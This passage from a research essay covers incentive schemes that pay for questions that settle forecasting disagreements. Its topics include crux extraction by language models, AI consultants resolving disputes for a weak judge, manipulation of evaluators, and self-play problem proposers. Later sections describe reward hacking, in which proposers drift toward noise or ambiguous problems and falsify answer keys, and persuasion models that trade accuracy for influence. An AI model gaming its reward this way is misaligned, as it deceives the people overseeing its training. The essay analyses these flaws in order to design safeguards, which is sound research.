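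The study also contains real cases like the winter question. For the concerned group, the question with the highest VOI was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It scored 9% of the maximum, but its median VOD was −5%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would signal higher risk, eight thought lower risk, and four thought neither. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

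Among questions resolving by 2030, each group would learn most from one about whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate had halved. The second question was also the most divergent of all, with a VOD of −10%, because most sceptics would ignore the researchers' views. One sceptic explained that if the researchers' arguments were unconvincing now, a change in their views would be no reason to change one's own.

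Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why no question did better. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, so sceptics can't expect large updates. Events before 2030 also reveal little about the rest of the century, and much of the dispute is about timing. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a broader set of disasters caused by AI, close to the concerned group's 40%. The two sides may also imagine different events when they read the same criteria. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a sceptic may picture a technicality, while a concerned participant may picture a system defying governments. The questions were assessed one at a time, so a combination of surprising answers could reduce the disagreement more.

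### Cruxes that appear only in the arguments

The collaboration found its cruxes by having people argue for weeks. With a language model, a sponsor can generate and compare many arguments with little effort. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a factual question on which separate runs of the same model disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. In CruxBench, a crux is instead any question whose answer should change the forecast of U.

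The method gives a model two finished forecasts of the same event and asks for the cruxes, the factual premises on which the forecasts disagree. It does this for every pair of forecasts, including pairs that reach the same conclusion. A small model then groups different wordings of the same crux by scoring how closely two texts match, which takes an estimated 86 times less computing power than using a language model as judge. For college basketball games with nine forecasts each, the 36 pairs per game typically yielded 28 distinct cruxes.

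Reber and colleagues tested whether a model could name these cruxes in advance, using 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus. For the games, the model predicted the cruxes from the same scouting reports it used for its forecasts. The researchers then took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the share of groups containing cruxes from both lists.

That share is hard to interpret on its own, because a crux unlike any other forms a group of one and cannot count as shared. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes in each list, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both labels after a shuffle, and a group of five has a 95% chance. Averaging these chances over all the groups gives the overlap expected if both lists had come from the same source.

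| Cruxes compared with those from many runs | Actual overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Named in advance, Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Extracted from one run, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Extracted from one run, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance overlapped less than shuffled ones in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. The gap remained with three other model families, and with stricter and looser definitions of a match. Asking for more specific cruxes reduced the gap by about a third in the basketball games, but only because the shuffled cruxes overlapped less.

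This result is less damning than it sounds when Reber and colleagues describe it as worse than a random shuffle. The shuffle represents two lists of the same kind, not a model guessing at random, so any two lists with different subjects will fall below it. One advance crux for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would be decisive, while one from the runs was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The second is easier to check but may matter less to the game's result. The comparison counts every crux equally, so it can't show whether the model missed the important ones. The models were also small, and for the Metaculus events the predictor hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts used.

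It makes sense for a sponsor to use this method to compare written forecasts from the two camps and extract the premises on which they differ. Evaluators can then give forecasts conditional on those premises, which would show which premises matter.

### Letting AI consultants settle their own dispute

Once two AI systems have found a crux, they might resolve it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with pairs of AI "consultants" advising a weaker judge model. In each round, each consultant reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step on which they differ, updates its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the exchange and answers. The researchers compared this with debate, in which each consultant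 must defend its first answer to the end.

The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was initially right. The figures are averages over two pairs of consultants, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

| Help given to the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
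| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The advantage was 21 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but 4 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that always accepted the stronger consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than any of the protocols, but it would have needed to know which consultant was stronger.

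The judge contributed very little. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. More than a third of those agreements were on the wrong answer, so a sponsor shouldn't treat agreement between two models as proof that they settled the crux correctly. The comparison with debate also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from naming a crux and how much came from letting consultants change their minds. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and their experiment didn't reward consultants for the cruxes they chose.

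### What happens when cruxes earn money

FRI paid participants in its collaboration by the hour, so they had little financial reason to misstate what would change their minds. A sponsor that pays for cruxes would give participants a financial reason to do so.

Suppose the council pays each adviser according to how far the other's forecast moves. Vera is 90% sure that the embankment is weak, in which case Omar's forecast would move from 30% to 75%, a change of 0.62 bits. She therefore expects to earn 0.56 bits from the question, eight times its VOI to her. Omar is just as sure of the opposite and expects to earn the same. This optimism is useful because it gives them both a reason to propose the question that would settle their dispute. The payments become a problem when only one of them has inside knowledge. If Vera has seen a draft of the inspection report, she can propose only the questions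 whose answers she knows will support her view.

A camp can also propose a question whose answer it controls. One of FRI's questions was whether experts chosen by the concerned team would judge that the problem of aligning AI had a solution in principle. Another depended on what five alignment researchers said about their beliefs. These questions did little harm in an unpaid exercise, but with money at stake the sponsor would have to let both sides approve the criteria and who judges the outcome.

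Overstating an update is harder to detect. Suppose that Omar would move only to 40% if the embankment were weak, and to 29% if it were sound. By claiming 75% and 25%, he raises the question's VOD from 61% of the maximum to 100%. If the council pays both advisers for a high VOD, the claim earns him money at once, and he thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will ask him to honour it. The less likely a side thinks an answer is, the less it risks by promising to be persuaded by it. Omar can also block a question whose answer might go against him by claiming that no answer would move him.

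One remedy is to make the conditional forecasts binding. Both advisers submit them before the inspection, and whichever forecast matches the answer becomes their official forecast of a flood, which the council later scores with a proper rule. If a Brier penalty of 1 costs $100, Omar's exaggeration costs him an expected

$100 × [0.1 × (0.75 − 0.40)² + 0.9 × (0.25 − 0.29)²] ≈ $1.37.

The penalty deters him only if it is larger than the bonus for exaggerating. Even a small bonus encourages some exaggeration, because the penalty grows with the square of the misstatement and is close to zero for small misstatements. If the council paid him five cents for every point by which he raised his forecast after a Yes, he would do best to exaggerate by about 22 points. Binding forecasts therefore work properly only if the people making them earn nothing from the question's VOD.

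The advisers could instead bet against each other on Q. If Vera and Omar each bet $100 at even odds on the embankment, each expects to win $80, and the inspection settles the bet long before anyone knows about the flood. Their willingness to bet is good evidence that they disagree about the answer, but no evidence that the answer matters to U, since they might bet just as eagerly on a football match.

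Paying for how much the gap actually narrows once Q is answered avoids relying on promises, but it gives both sides an incentive to exaggerate their disagreement at the start and falsely report agreement at the end. Recording their forecasts before announcing the scheme would prevent the exaggeration but not the false agreement.

The safest arrangement is to pay a proposer from neither camp for the question's VOD, and to pay the camps only for the accuracy of their binding forecasts. An adviser who wants a question investigated, or wants to prevent that, could still distort a forecast, but would lose money. No experiment has tested this arrangement. When U won't resolve for decades, the sponsor can at least compare the updates people promised with the ones they make. This will be possible for the METR question by the end of 2030, if FRI asks Blake, Yael and the other participants for new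 forecasts once the answer is known.

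## Guarding against manipulation of the evaluators' beliefs

Omar misreported a belief when he overstated how far an inspection would move his flood forecast. A proposer can also inflate the reward by changing what evaluators believe at the times when the sponsor measures their beliefs, even if the evaluators report truthfully.

### Pushing the prior away first

In the running example, evaluators give U a 30% chance, and a Yes to Q moves them to 60%, which earns the proposer 0.277 bits. Suppose that before submitting the question, the proposer circulates a flawed argument that lowers the evaluators' forecast to 20%. If the answer exposes the flaw, they still end up at 60% after a Yes, and the payment is 0.551 bits. After a No, their forecast stays at 20% and the proposer earns nothing. The average payment rises from 0.097 to 0.138 bits.

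In general, if evaluators finish where they would have finished anyway, moving a correct prior p to a false value q adds

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the expected payment. This is positive in both directions, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to Q. Pushing the forecast up to 40% would also have worked, adding 0.031 bits. Accuracy gain has the same weakness, because it too starts from the old forecast. A proposer who has made that forecast worse gets paid for repairing it.

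The trick fails if evaluators keep believing the flawed argument. A Yes then raises their forecast from 20% to only 47%, a No lowers it to 13%, and the average payment falls to 0.085 bits. The proposer therefore needs the error to disappear in time, and persuasion does tend to wear off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, a forecast pushed from 30% to 20% would drift back to about 26% within a month. Even a question about a football match would then earn 0.015 bits, almost as much as the best model in CruxBench averaged.

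This attack is recognisable because the forecast moves shortly before the submission and moves back afterwards, whatever the answer. Augenblick and Rabin's test should also show more belief movement than uncertainty reduction. The obvious defence is for the sponsor to measure changes from a forecast it recorded before anyone submitted a question.

### Loaded wording and lopsided criteria

Proposers usually submit a question with background, definitions, resolution criteria and a reason why the answer matters, any of which can sway evaluators. "Will the inspection confirm that the neglected embankment is weak?" presumes the weakness and suggests that someone is to blame. A neutral wording is "Will the inspection rate the embankment below the safety standard?" Suppose the loaded version raises evaluators' estimate to 70% after a Yes answer, when 60% would be right. The payment for belief movement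 then rises from 0.277 to 0.489 bits, while the expected accuracy gain falls from 0.277 to 0.244 bits. The sponsor can measure the effect of wording by showing the proposer's version to half of the evaluators and a neutral version to the rest.

A question can also mislead evaluators if its title is alarming but its criteria are easily met. FRI's question about a deceptive AI had this fault by accident, since a company's own safety report could have resolved it. Evaluators who go by the title may give Yes a 25% chance when the criteria make it 50% likely, which raises the average payment to 0.157 bits. Over many such questions, the answer will be Yes more often than evaluators expected. If they expected 5 Yes answers in 20 questions, the probability of getting 10 or more by chance would be 1.4%. Such an excess is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the titles were misleading,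 because a proposer who knew the answers beforehand, or caused them, would produce the same pattern.

Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some idea of how far text can change people's views, and how much accuracy is lost in doing so. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

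To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's mind, then used this reward model to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. With open-weight Llama models, it increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no significant gain in persuasion. Accuracy fell much more between two commercial releases of GPT-4o than it did with the reward model. OpenAI's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on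 average.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and those that made the most also tended to get more of them wrong. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. Correcting every factual error in a proposer's background text might therefore not make it much less persuasive.

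The reward model selects whatever moves the listener, whether or not it is true, and a proposer paid for belief movement has much the same incentive. Questions leave less room for persuasion, though. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, so a sponsor can reduce the risk by forbidding contact between proposers and evaluators and by keeping background short. Evaluators who earn a proper score for their probabilities should also be harder to move than the study's participants, who gave opinions about policy with no reward for accuracy, but the study didn't test this. Proposers who aren't skilled persuaders can still be dangerous. The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports AI beating human experts.

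### Bringing about the answer

A proposer who can guarantee a Yes answer earns 0.277 bits instead of an average of 0.097. If the sponsor pays $10,000 per bit, the extra 0.18 bits are worth $1,800, so the proposer profits if causing a Yes costs less than that. Prediction markets have a similar problem. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models traders who later help decide the event they are betting on, such as congressional staff who bet on a vote.

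Suppose the question is whether a resident will report a crack in the embankment. If the proposer gets a friend to make a false report, the Yes is not evidence about floods, and evaluators should have kept their flood forecast at 30%. Rewarding belief movement still gives the proposer 0.277 bits, while rewarding accuracy gain subtracts 0.265 bits on average. But if the proposer damages the embankment, the flood risk rises and accuracy gain gives the full reward, because a formula based only on forecasts and outcomes can't distinguish discovering a danger from creating one.

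The sponsor therefore needs a rule about which questions are eligible. The rule can exclude questions whose answers the proposer or an associate could influence, and favor questions about facts that are already fixed but not yet known, such as last winter's snowfall. But these are also the facts a proposer is most likely to have looked up.

Evaluators can also have a reason to influence events, but toward predictable outcomes, because those give them better scores. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For some patients, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster gets the best expected score on these patients by predicting exactly 70%. They then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger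 the care, save most of the patients, and raise the expected penalty to at least 0.41.

Hudson proposes paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict then raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities, the person asking for forecasts can always choose the option they prefer and still get honest forecasts about it. In principle, this would let a sponsor always investigate the best-rated question, without the lottery from the section on conditional forecasts. The method works only if the forecasters compete, because if they share their earnings, the total is zero whatever they report. It also doesn't carry over to proposers. A proposer who stages a surprising answer to one question doesn't raise the other proposers' payments,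 so subtracting those payments wouldn't remove the incentive to do this.

### Trading on the reward and colluding with evaluators

When a market price determines the reward, the proposer can trade in that market. Suppose the sponsor pays R dollars per bit of price movement, and the market rewards traders by the logarithmic score at b dollars per bit. If the correct price is 30% and the proposer pushes it down to 20% before the answer arrives, the proposer loses an expected 0.041b dollars on the trades, but the expected reward rises by 0.041R dollars. The attack is profitable if R is larger than b and nobody corrects the price before the answer arrives.

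Pushing the price after the answer is much cheaper. If 60% is the right price after a Yes, moving it to 65% costs an expected 0.008b and adds 0.098R to the reward. This is profitable unless the market's rate, b, is at least about 13 times the sponsor's rate, R. Smaller pushes are profitable at almost any market rate, because the trading loss shrinks with the square of the push, while the extra reward shrinks only in proportion to the push.

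*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reviews earlier research on manipulation, which was mostly reassuring. Other traders in laboratory markets anticipated manipulators and gave their orders less weight, and attempts in real markets moved prices only briefly. But a brief move is enough to distort a proposer's reward if the sponsor bases it on a comparison of average prices over 24 hours. The paper's own study is of traders who interfere with the price on which a contract settles, and it finds that they harm both other traders and the accuracy of that underlying price. A proposer whose reward depends on a market price has a similar incentive to interfere with it.

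Small markets are probably the most vulnerable to manipulation. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) argues that more traders should make a market harder to manipulate, while *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites evidence that traders with enough money or motivation can keep a price wrong for meaningful periods. The sponsor should look for price moves that reverse within days and for heavy trading by a few accounts around the time of the answer. It can also measure the price move again a week later and pay for the smaller of the two measurements. It can ban proposers from trading, but they may trade under other names.

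A private panel avoids the trading problem but makes it easier to bribe an evaluator. Suppose ten evaluators would all honestly report 60% after a Yes, but one reports 90% instead. The average rises to 63%, and at $10,000 per bit the proposer earns an extra $570. If a Brier penalty of 1 costs the evaluator $100, the false report costs them $9 on average. Using the panel's median instead of the average removes the gain from bribing a single evaluator, though not from bribing most of them. The sponsor can also draw evaluators at random for each question, keep their names secret, and check whether any evaluator consistently changes their forecast more on one proposer's questions than on everyone else's.

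### Prizes for changing minds

Several organisations have offered money to anyone who could change their beliefs. They mostly paid for arguments rather than questions, but they still had to decide whose beliefs counted and who would judge the change.

The largest offer came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed the probabilities the fund wanted people to challenge and the changes to them that would earn a prize. AGI here means AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour in general.

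| Proposition | Fund's probability | $500,000 for a move to | $1.5 million for a move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Publishing the priors stopped entrants from shifting the starting point, but the thresholds encouraged exaggeration. An analysis that raised the first probability from 15% to 30% could win at most $200,000, for serving as a standard reference on the subject. Raising it to 35% instead added at least $300,000. The thresholds also rewarded information unevenly, since a move from 15% to 35% is four times as large in bits as one from 15% to 7%.

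The Fund judged the entries itself, at its own discretion, and the probabilities were Nick Beckstead's alone. A panel of superforecasters was to review some of the entries and could recommend prizes that the Fund had wrongly withheld. This protected entrants from a stubborn sponsor, but the panel could not cancel a prize given to a persuasive but mistaken analysis. In the comments, two readers said that entering was difficult because they didn't know which cruxes the Fund's numbers depended on. FTX went bankrupt before the Fund could pay, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid, so the contest provides little evidence about whether such large prizes work.

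Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with six prizes totalling $225,000. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the assessment and clarifying concepts for 33%, and an essay could succeed by identifying a crux even if no judge's probability changed. Open Philanthropy kept the panel anonymous so that entrants couldn't target one person's beliefs, though it published the range of the judges' probabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the listener made them only 0.43 points more persuasive, but a contestant who knows a judge's cruxes can tailor an argument more closely than a model given a participant's age and politics. Open Philanthropy's judges graded blind only in the first round, which checked that entries were made in good faith.

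In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft writes that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The prizes were meant to reward changes in the judges' probabilities, but the announcement doesn't report how far any judge's probability moved, so outsiders can't compare the prizes with those changes.

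In 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell offered prizes for criticism of its published cost-effectiveness models. It received 49 entries and gave two winners $20,000 each, eight runners-up $5,000 each and the rest $500 each. One winning entry seemed likely to change the estimate for a water programme by 5% to 10%, and GiveWell expected no charity to join or leave its recommended list. These effects are modest, but GiveWell could check them by recalculating the model, so an entry's success depended less on how persuasive it was.

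Proposers who write their own criteria can protect themselves by wording them broadly, as a contest by Mike Lindell, the founder of the American company MyPillow, shows. Lindell offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data presented as evidence of election fraud did not come from the November 2020 election. ABA Journal's *MyPillow CEO doesn't have to pay $5M* explains that the rules required proof "to a 100% degree of certainty" that the data did not reflect information related to the election. A software expert showed that the files lacked the internet traffic records that Lindell had promised. The contest's judges rejected his claim, an arbitration panel upheld it, and an appeals court overturned the award in 2025 because the written rules never mentioned such records. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

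Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a debate about the origin of COVID-19 in which Saar Wilf, founder of the analysis project Rootclaim, and Peter Miller each staked $100,000. They chose two judges together and paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. Miller argued that the virus came from animals, and won. Wilf was not persuaded, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a laboratory leak. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that when the judges couldn't decide between two numbers, they settled on something like an average, which favoured whoever had offered the more extreme one. The judges said their calculations only supplemented their reasoning. But the concern applies to any panel that hears conditional probabilities from interested parties, which is a reason to collect the evaluators' own forecasts first.

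Rootclaim also rewards evidence alone. Under its Rootclaim Challenge rules, someone whose new evidence makes Rootclaim withdraw a challenge receives $1,000, a hundredth of the usual debate stake. Someone with decisive evidence would therefore gain much more by saving it for a debate.

### Which safeguards stop which attacks

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prior recorded before submission | Shifting the prior | Campaigns before the recording date, and every later attack |
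| Evaluators who don't know the proposer | Deference to a famous name, and some collusion | Loaded wording, staged answers, and proposers who identify themselves privately |
| Independent wording and resolution | Loaded wording, lopsided criteria and biased rulings | Staged answers, trading and bribed evaluators |
| A rival paid to supply missing context | One-sided background | Staged answers, trading, and a rival who is secretly a partner |
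| Later audits against accuracy | Overreaction and staged answers that say nothing about U | Answers that the proposer causes by really changing U, and a shifted prior if the audit uses it as the baseline |

If the sponsor records the prior early, it also pays for changes in belief caused by other news that arrives before the answer. It can correct for this by withholding the answer from a random half of the evaluators for a day and paying only for the difference between the two groups. This comparison also cancels the effect of a false argument that is losing influence equally in both groups, but an argument that the answer itself refutes will still inflate the payment unless the sponsor also measures from the earlier prior.

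Rewording a question independently can remove what made it valuable. FRI's criteria, for example, dropped the feeble response that an interviewee had imagined. The proposer should therefore be able to object to the new version, but not change it, before evaluators see it. If U resolves soon enough, the sponsor should pay both the proposer and the rival for accuracy gain, so that secret partners can't profit by moving the forecast away and then back.

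The sponsor doesn't have to audit every question. It can normally pay for belief movement but pay for accuracy gain on a random share of questions, without saying in advance which ones. A staged Yes that is uninformative about U then earns 0.277 bits if unaudited and loses 0.265 if audited, while an honest question averages 0.097 bits either way. Once the sponsor audits about a third of the questions, staging earns no more on average than asking an honest question, even if staging costs the proposer nothing. If U won't resolve for decades, the sponsor can ask the same proposers for questions about subjects that resolve sooner, audit those, and stop accepting questions from anyone whose answers repeatedly make the forecasts worse.

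## Training AI systems to ask informative questions

A sponsor can also train a model to ask informative questions through reinforcement learning, using any of the payment formulas from earlier sections as the reward. The model produces many candidate questions, a program calculates a numerical reward for each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that questions with above-average rewards become more likely.

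Accuracy gain loses most of its drawbacks when it is used to train AI systems. A model can't refuse to take part, so the sponsor can subtract points for misleading questions without needing a deposit or a bonus. Luck also matters less over many questions. In the running example, accuracy gain averages 0.097 bits with a standard deviation of 0.53 bits, but the standard error of the average over 10,000 such questions is only 0.005 bits. The sponsor doesn't have to wait for U to resolve either, because it can train the model on ultimate questions that have already resolved, provided they resolved after the model's training data ended. CruxBench found that such questions are scarce, though.

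The same scale magnifies any flaw in the reward. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of one kind of question over another by e^d, where d is the difference between their average rewards. In the previous section, staging a Yes answer earned 0.18 bits more than asking honestly. If 1% of a proposer's questions used this trick at first, 99% would use it after about 51 updates. A trick with a tenth of the advantage would take about 510 updates to spread as far. A human proposer might never notice such a small advantage, or might decline to use it.

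### Rewards for expected information gain

The simplest reward is a question's VOI, calculated before anyone knows the answer. Researchers call this expected information gain, and have mostly studied it where U has a known list of possible answers. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) uses the game Twenty Questions, in which one player tries to identify an item by asking the other yes-or-no questions. If all the remaining items are equally likely, a question's value is the entropy of its answer, H(answer). With eight items left, a question that splits them evenly is worth 1 bit, while one that separates a single item from the other seven is worth 0.54 bits.

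Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, played every role. It also labelled every item Yes or No for each question it generated, which showed how the question split the items. From 10,000 games, the researchers built 55,000 pairs of questions, each with one that split the items evenly and one worth less than 0.8 bits. Since a split of six to two is worth 0.81 bits, the weaker question split the eight items seven to one or not at all. The researchers then trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes it more likely to produce the better question in each pair. The table shows results before and after training. The last two columns cover successful games only.

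| Items in the test | Games won at the first attempt | Questions needed | Average information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new items from familiar categories | 56.7% → 68.9% | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| 8 everyday things | 51.1% → 61.1% | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| 8 celebrities | 71.1% → 72.2% | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| 29 mixed items | 17.2% → 31.0% | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

The questions improved, but the model was still far from perfect play, which needs only three questions to narrow eight items down to one. With 29 items, it won more often even though its questions became slightly less informative, so something else must explain the improvement. Examples of bad questions also seem to help. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate games made up of perfect questions, it won fewer games than before on all three eight-item tests.

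*Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (Chopra and Shah, 2025) uses information gain to choose questions during a conversation, without retraining the model. A language model suggests several questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining possibilities by the answer they would produce. A search algorithm then explores sequences of questions, spends more time on promising ones, and picks the next question with the highest expected total reward. After a successful conversation, the system adds a bonus to the questions that led to the answer, with the largest bonuses for the earliest questions, and uses these bonuses in similar cases. Chopra and Shah tested the system on medical diagnosis, troubleshooting and Twenty Questions, with a language model playing the user. Success rates were on average 12% higher than with the best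 earlier method, and the search needed about a tenth as many calls to the model.

Both methods count possibilities instead of weighting them by probability, so they can choose the less informative question. Suppose a patient has an 85% chance of flu and a 5% chance each of pneumonia, asthma and enteritis. Asking about difficulty breathing separates pneumonia and asthma from the other two, so it scores a full bit, but given these probabilities it provides only 0.47 bits on average. A reliable flu test separates flu from the other three, so it scores at most 0.81 bits, but it provides 0.61 on average. A sponsor can correct this by using evaluators' probabilities instead of counts.

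Both methods also assume that each item has a definite answer. Suppose the model asks whether an animal is "interesting" and labels each of the eight animals at random. The question then scores 0.90 bits on average. If the other player also answers at random, the answer reveals nothing about the animal. The correct formula subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the item were known:

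information gain = H(answer) − H(answer | item).

For the random question, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The sponsor can estimate the second term by having the model label each item several times. Mazzaccara and her co-authors inspected their dialogues and assume that most labels were accurate, apart from hard cases such as whether a dinosaur is living. But longer training on the uncorrected score could lead a proposer to ask vaguer questions.

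### One model sets problems for another

In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The aim is to improve the solver without problems written by people, so a problem is valuable if the solver learns something from it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model in both roles, with problems about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the solver is right.

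Zhao and his co-authors want to reward the proposer for how much a problem is expected to improve the solver. They approximate this by having the solver attempt the problem several times and calculating its solve rate s. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues published later in 2025, has a separate "challenger" and solver, which *LongZero* (2026) describes as evolving together. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) associates R-Zero with the reward 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is also zero when s is 0 or 1.

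| Successful attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas favour problems of middling difficulty. With Absolute Zero's formula, if each of the solver's eight attempts has a probability p of success, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. The expected reward is lower for almost impossible problems because the solver will often fail all eight attempts.

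These rewards can produce useful problems. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The exact reward formula may matter less than the rest of the system. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* used R-Zero's formula in Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2%.

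### The attraction to noise

The solve rate measures how uncertain the solver is about the answer to a problem, not how much it can learn from the answer. Suppose a solver correctly answers half of a proposer's puzzles and half of its questions about coin tosses. R-Zero's formula initially gives both kinds of problem the maximum reward of 1. Training then raises the solve rate on puzzles to 90%, which cuts their reward to 0.2, while the reward for coin tosses stays at 1. Unless the proposer keeps inventing harder puzzles, training will shift it towards coin tosses. Ambiguous problems have the same advantage if half of the solver's attempts follow one reading and half the other.

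Absolute Zero therefore checks each proposed program before using it. The program must run without errors, must not use certain risky software packages, and must give the same output when run twice. A program that tosses a coin passes the last check half the time, but the proposer loses a point when it fails. On average such a program earns about −0.25, so the check is a good deterrent.

Checking that a program always gives the same output can't remove every problem that behaves like a coin toss. For example, a program could scramble a large number through a long series of multiplications and report whether the result is odd. It would pass the check because its output never changes. But a solver that can't do the arithmetic would be right half the time, so the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a problem that teaches almost nothing.

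Checking answers is harder when the proposer also supplies the answer key. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes between checking the solver's attempts against the program's real output and checking them against the output the proposer claims. The second method can reward the proposer for a false answer. If the solver gets an easy problem right seven times out of eight, the proposer should earn 0.125 under Absolute Zero's formula. If the proposer claimed that the solver's one wrong answer was correct, it would earn 0.875, because only one attempt in eight would match.

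*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) gives no reward for problems with a very low solve rate, because their official answers are often wrong. Of the problems that passed this filter, 73% had correct answers. Among all proposed problems, the share with correct answers rose from 50% to 59% over 200 training steps. A stricter cut-off would have removed more problems with wrong answers, but also more hard problems with correct ones, because both kinds can have low solve rates.

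*Search Self-play* (2025) uses a more informative check for questions that require searching for documents. The proposer earns a high reward when the solver fails, but a question counts only if the solver can answer it after reading the documents that the proposer found. A question about a coin toss would usually fail this check unless the documents reported the result. The check comes closer to measuring the value of information because it tests whether evidence would turn a wrong answer into a right one, though it doesn't measure whether anybody needs the answer.

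Another option is to stop rewarding difficulty. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest schedule that meets some constraints. Its reward is a product of three factors:

reward = validity × correctness × structure.

Validity is zero if standard software can't solve the problem, so an impossible problem gets no reward however difficult it looks. Correctness is lower if the proposer's own code gives the wrong answer, and structure measures whether the problem has features useful for training. This reward worked better than one based on the solve rate, but the designers had to know which features were useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer based on the direction in which its problems change the solver, and applies this to coding and computer-checked proofs. This reward needs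 a standard for which direction counts as progress, as does a sponsor who pays for changes in an evaluator's beliefs.

### Market making

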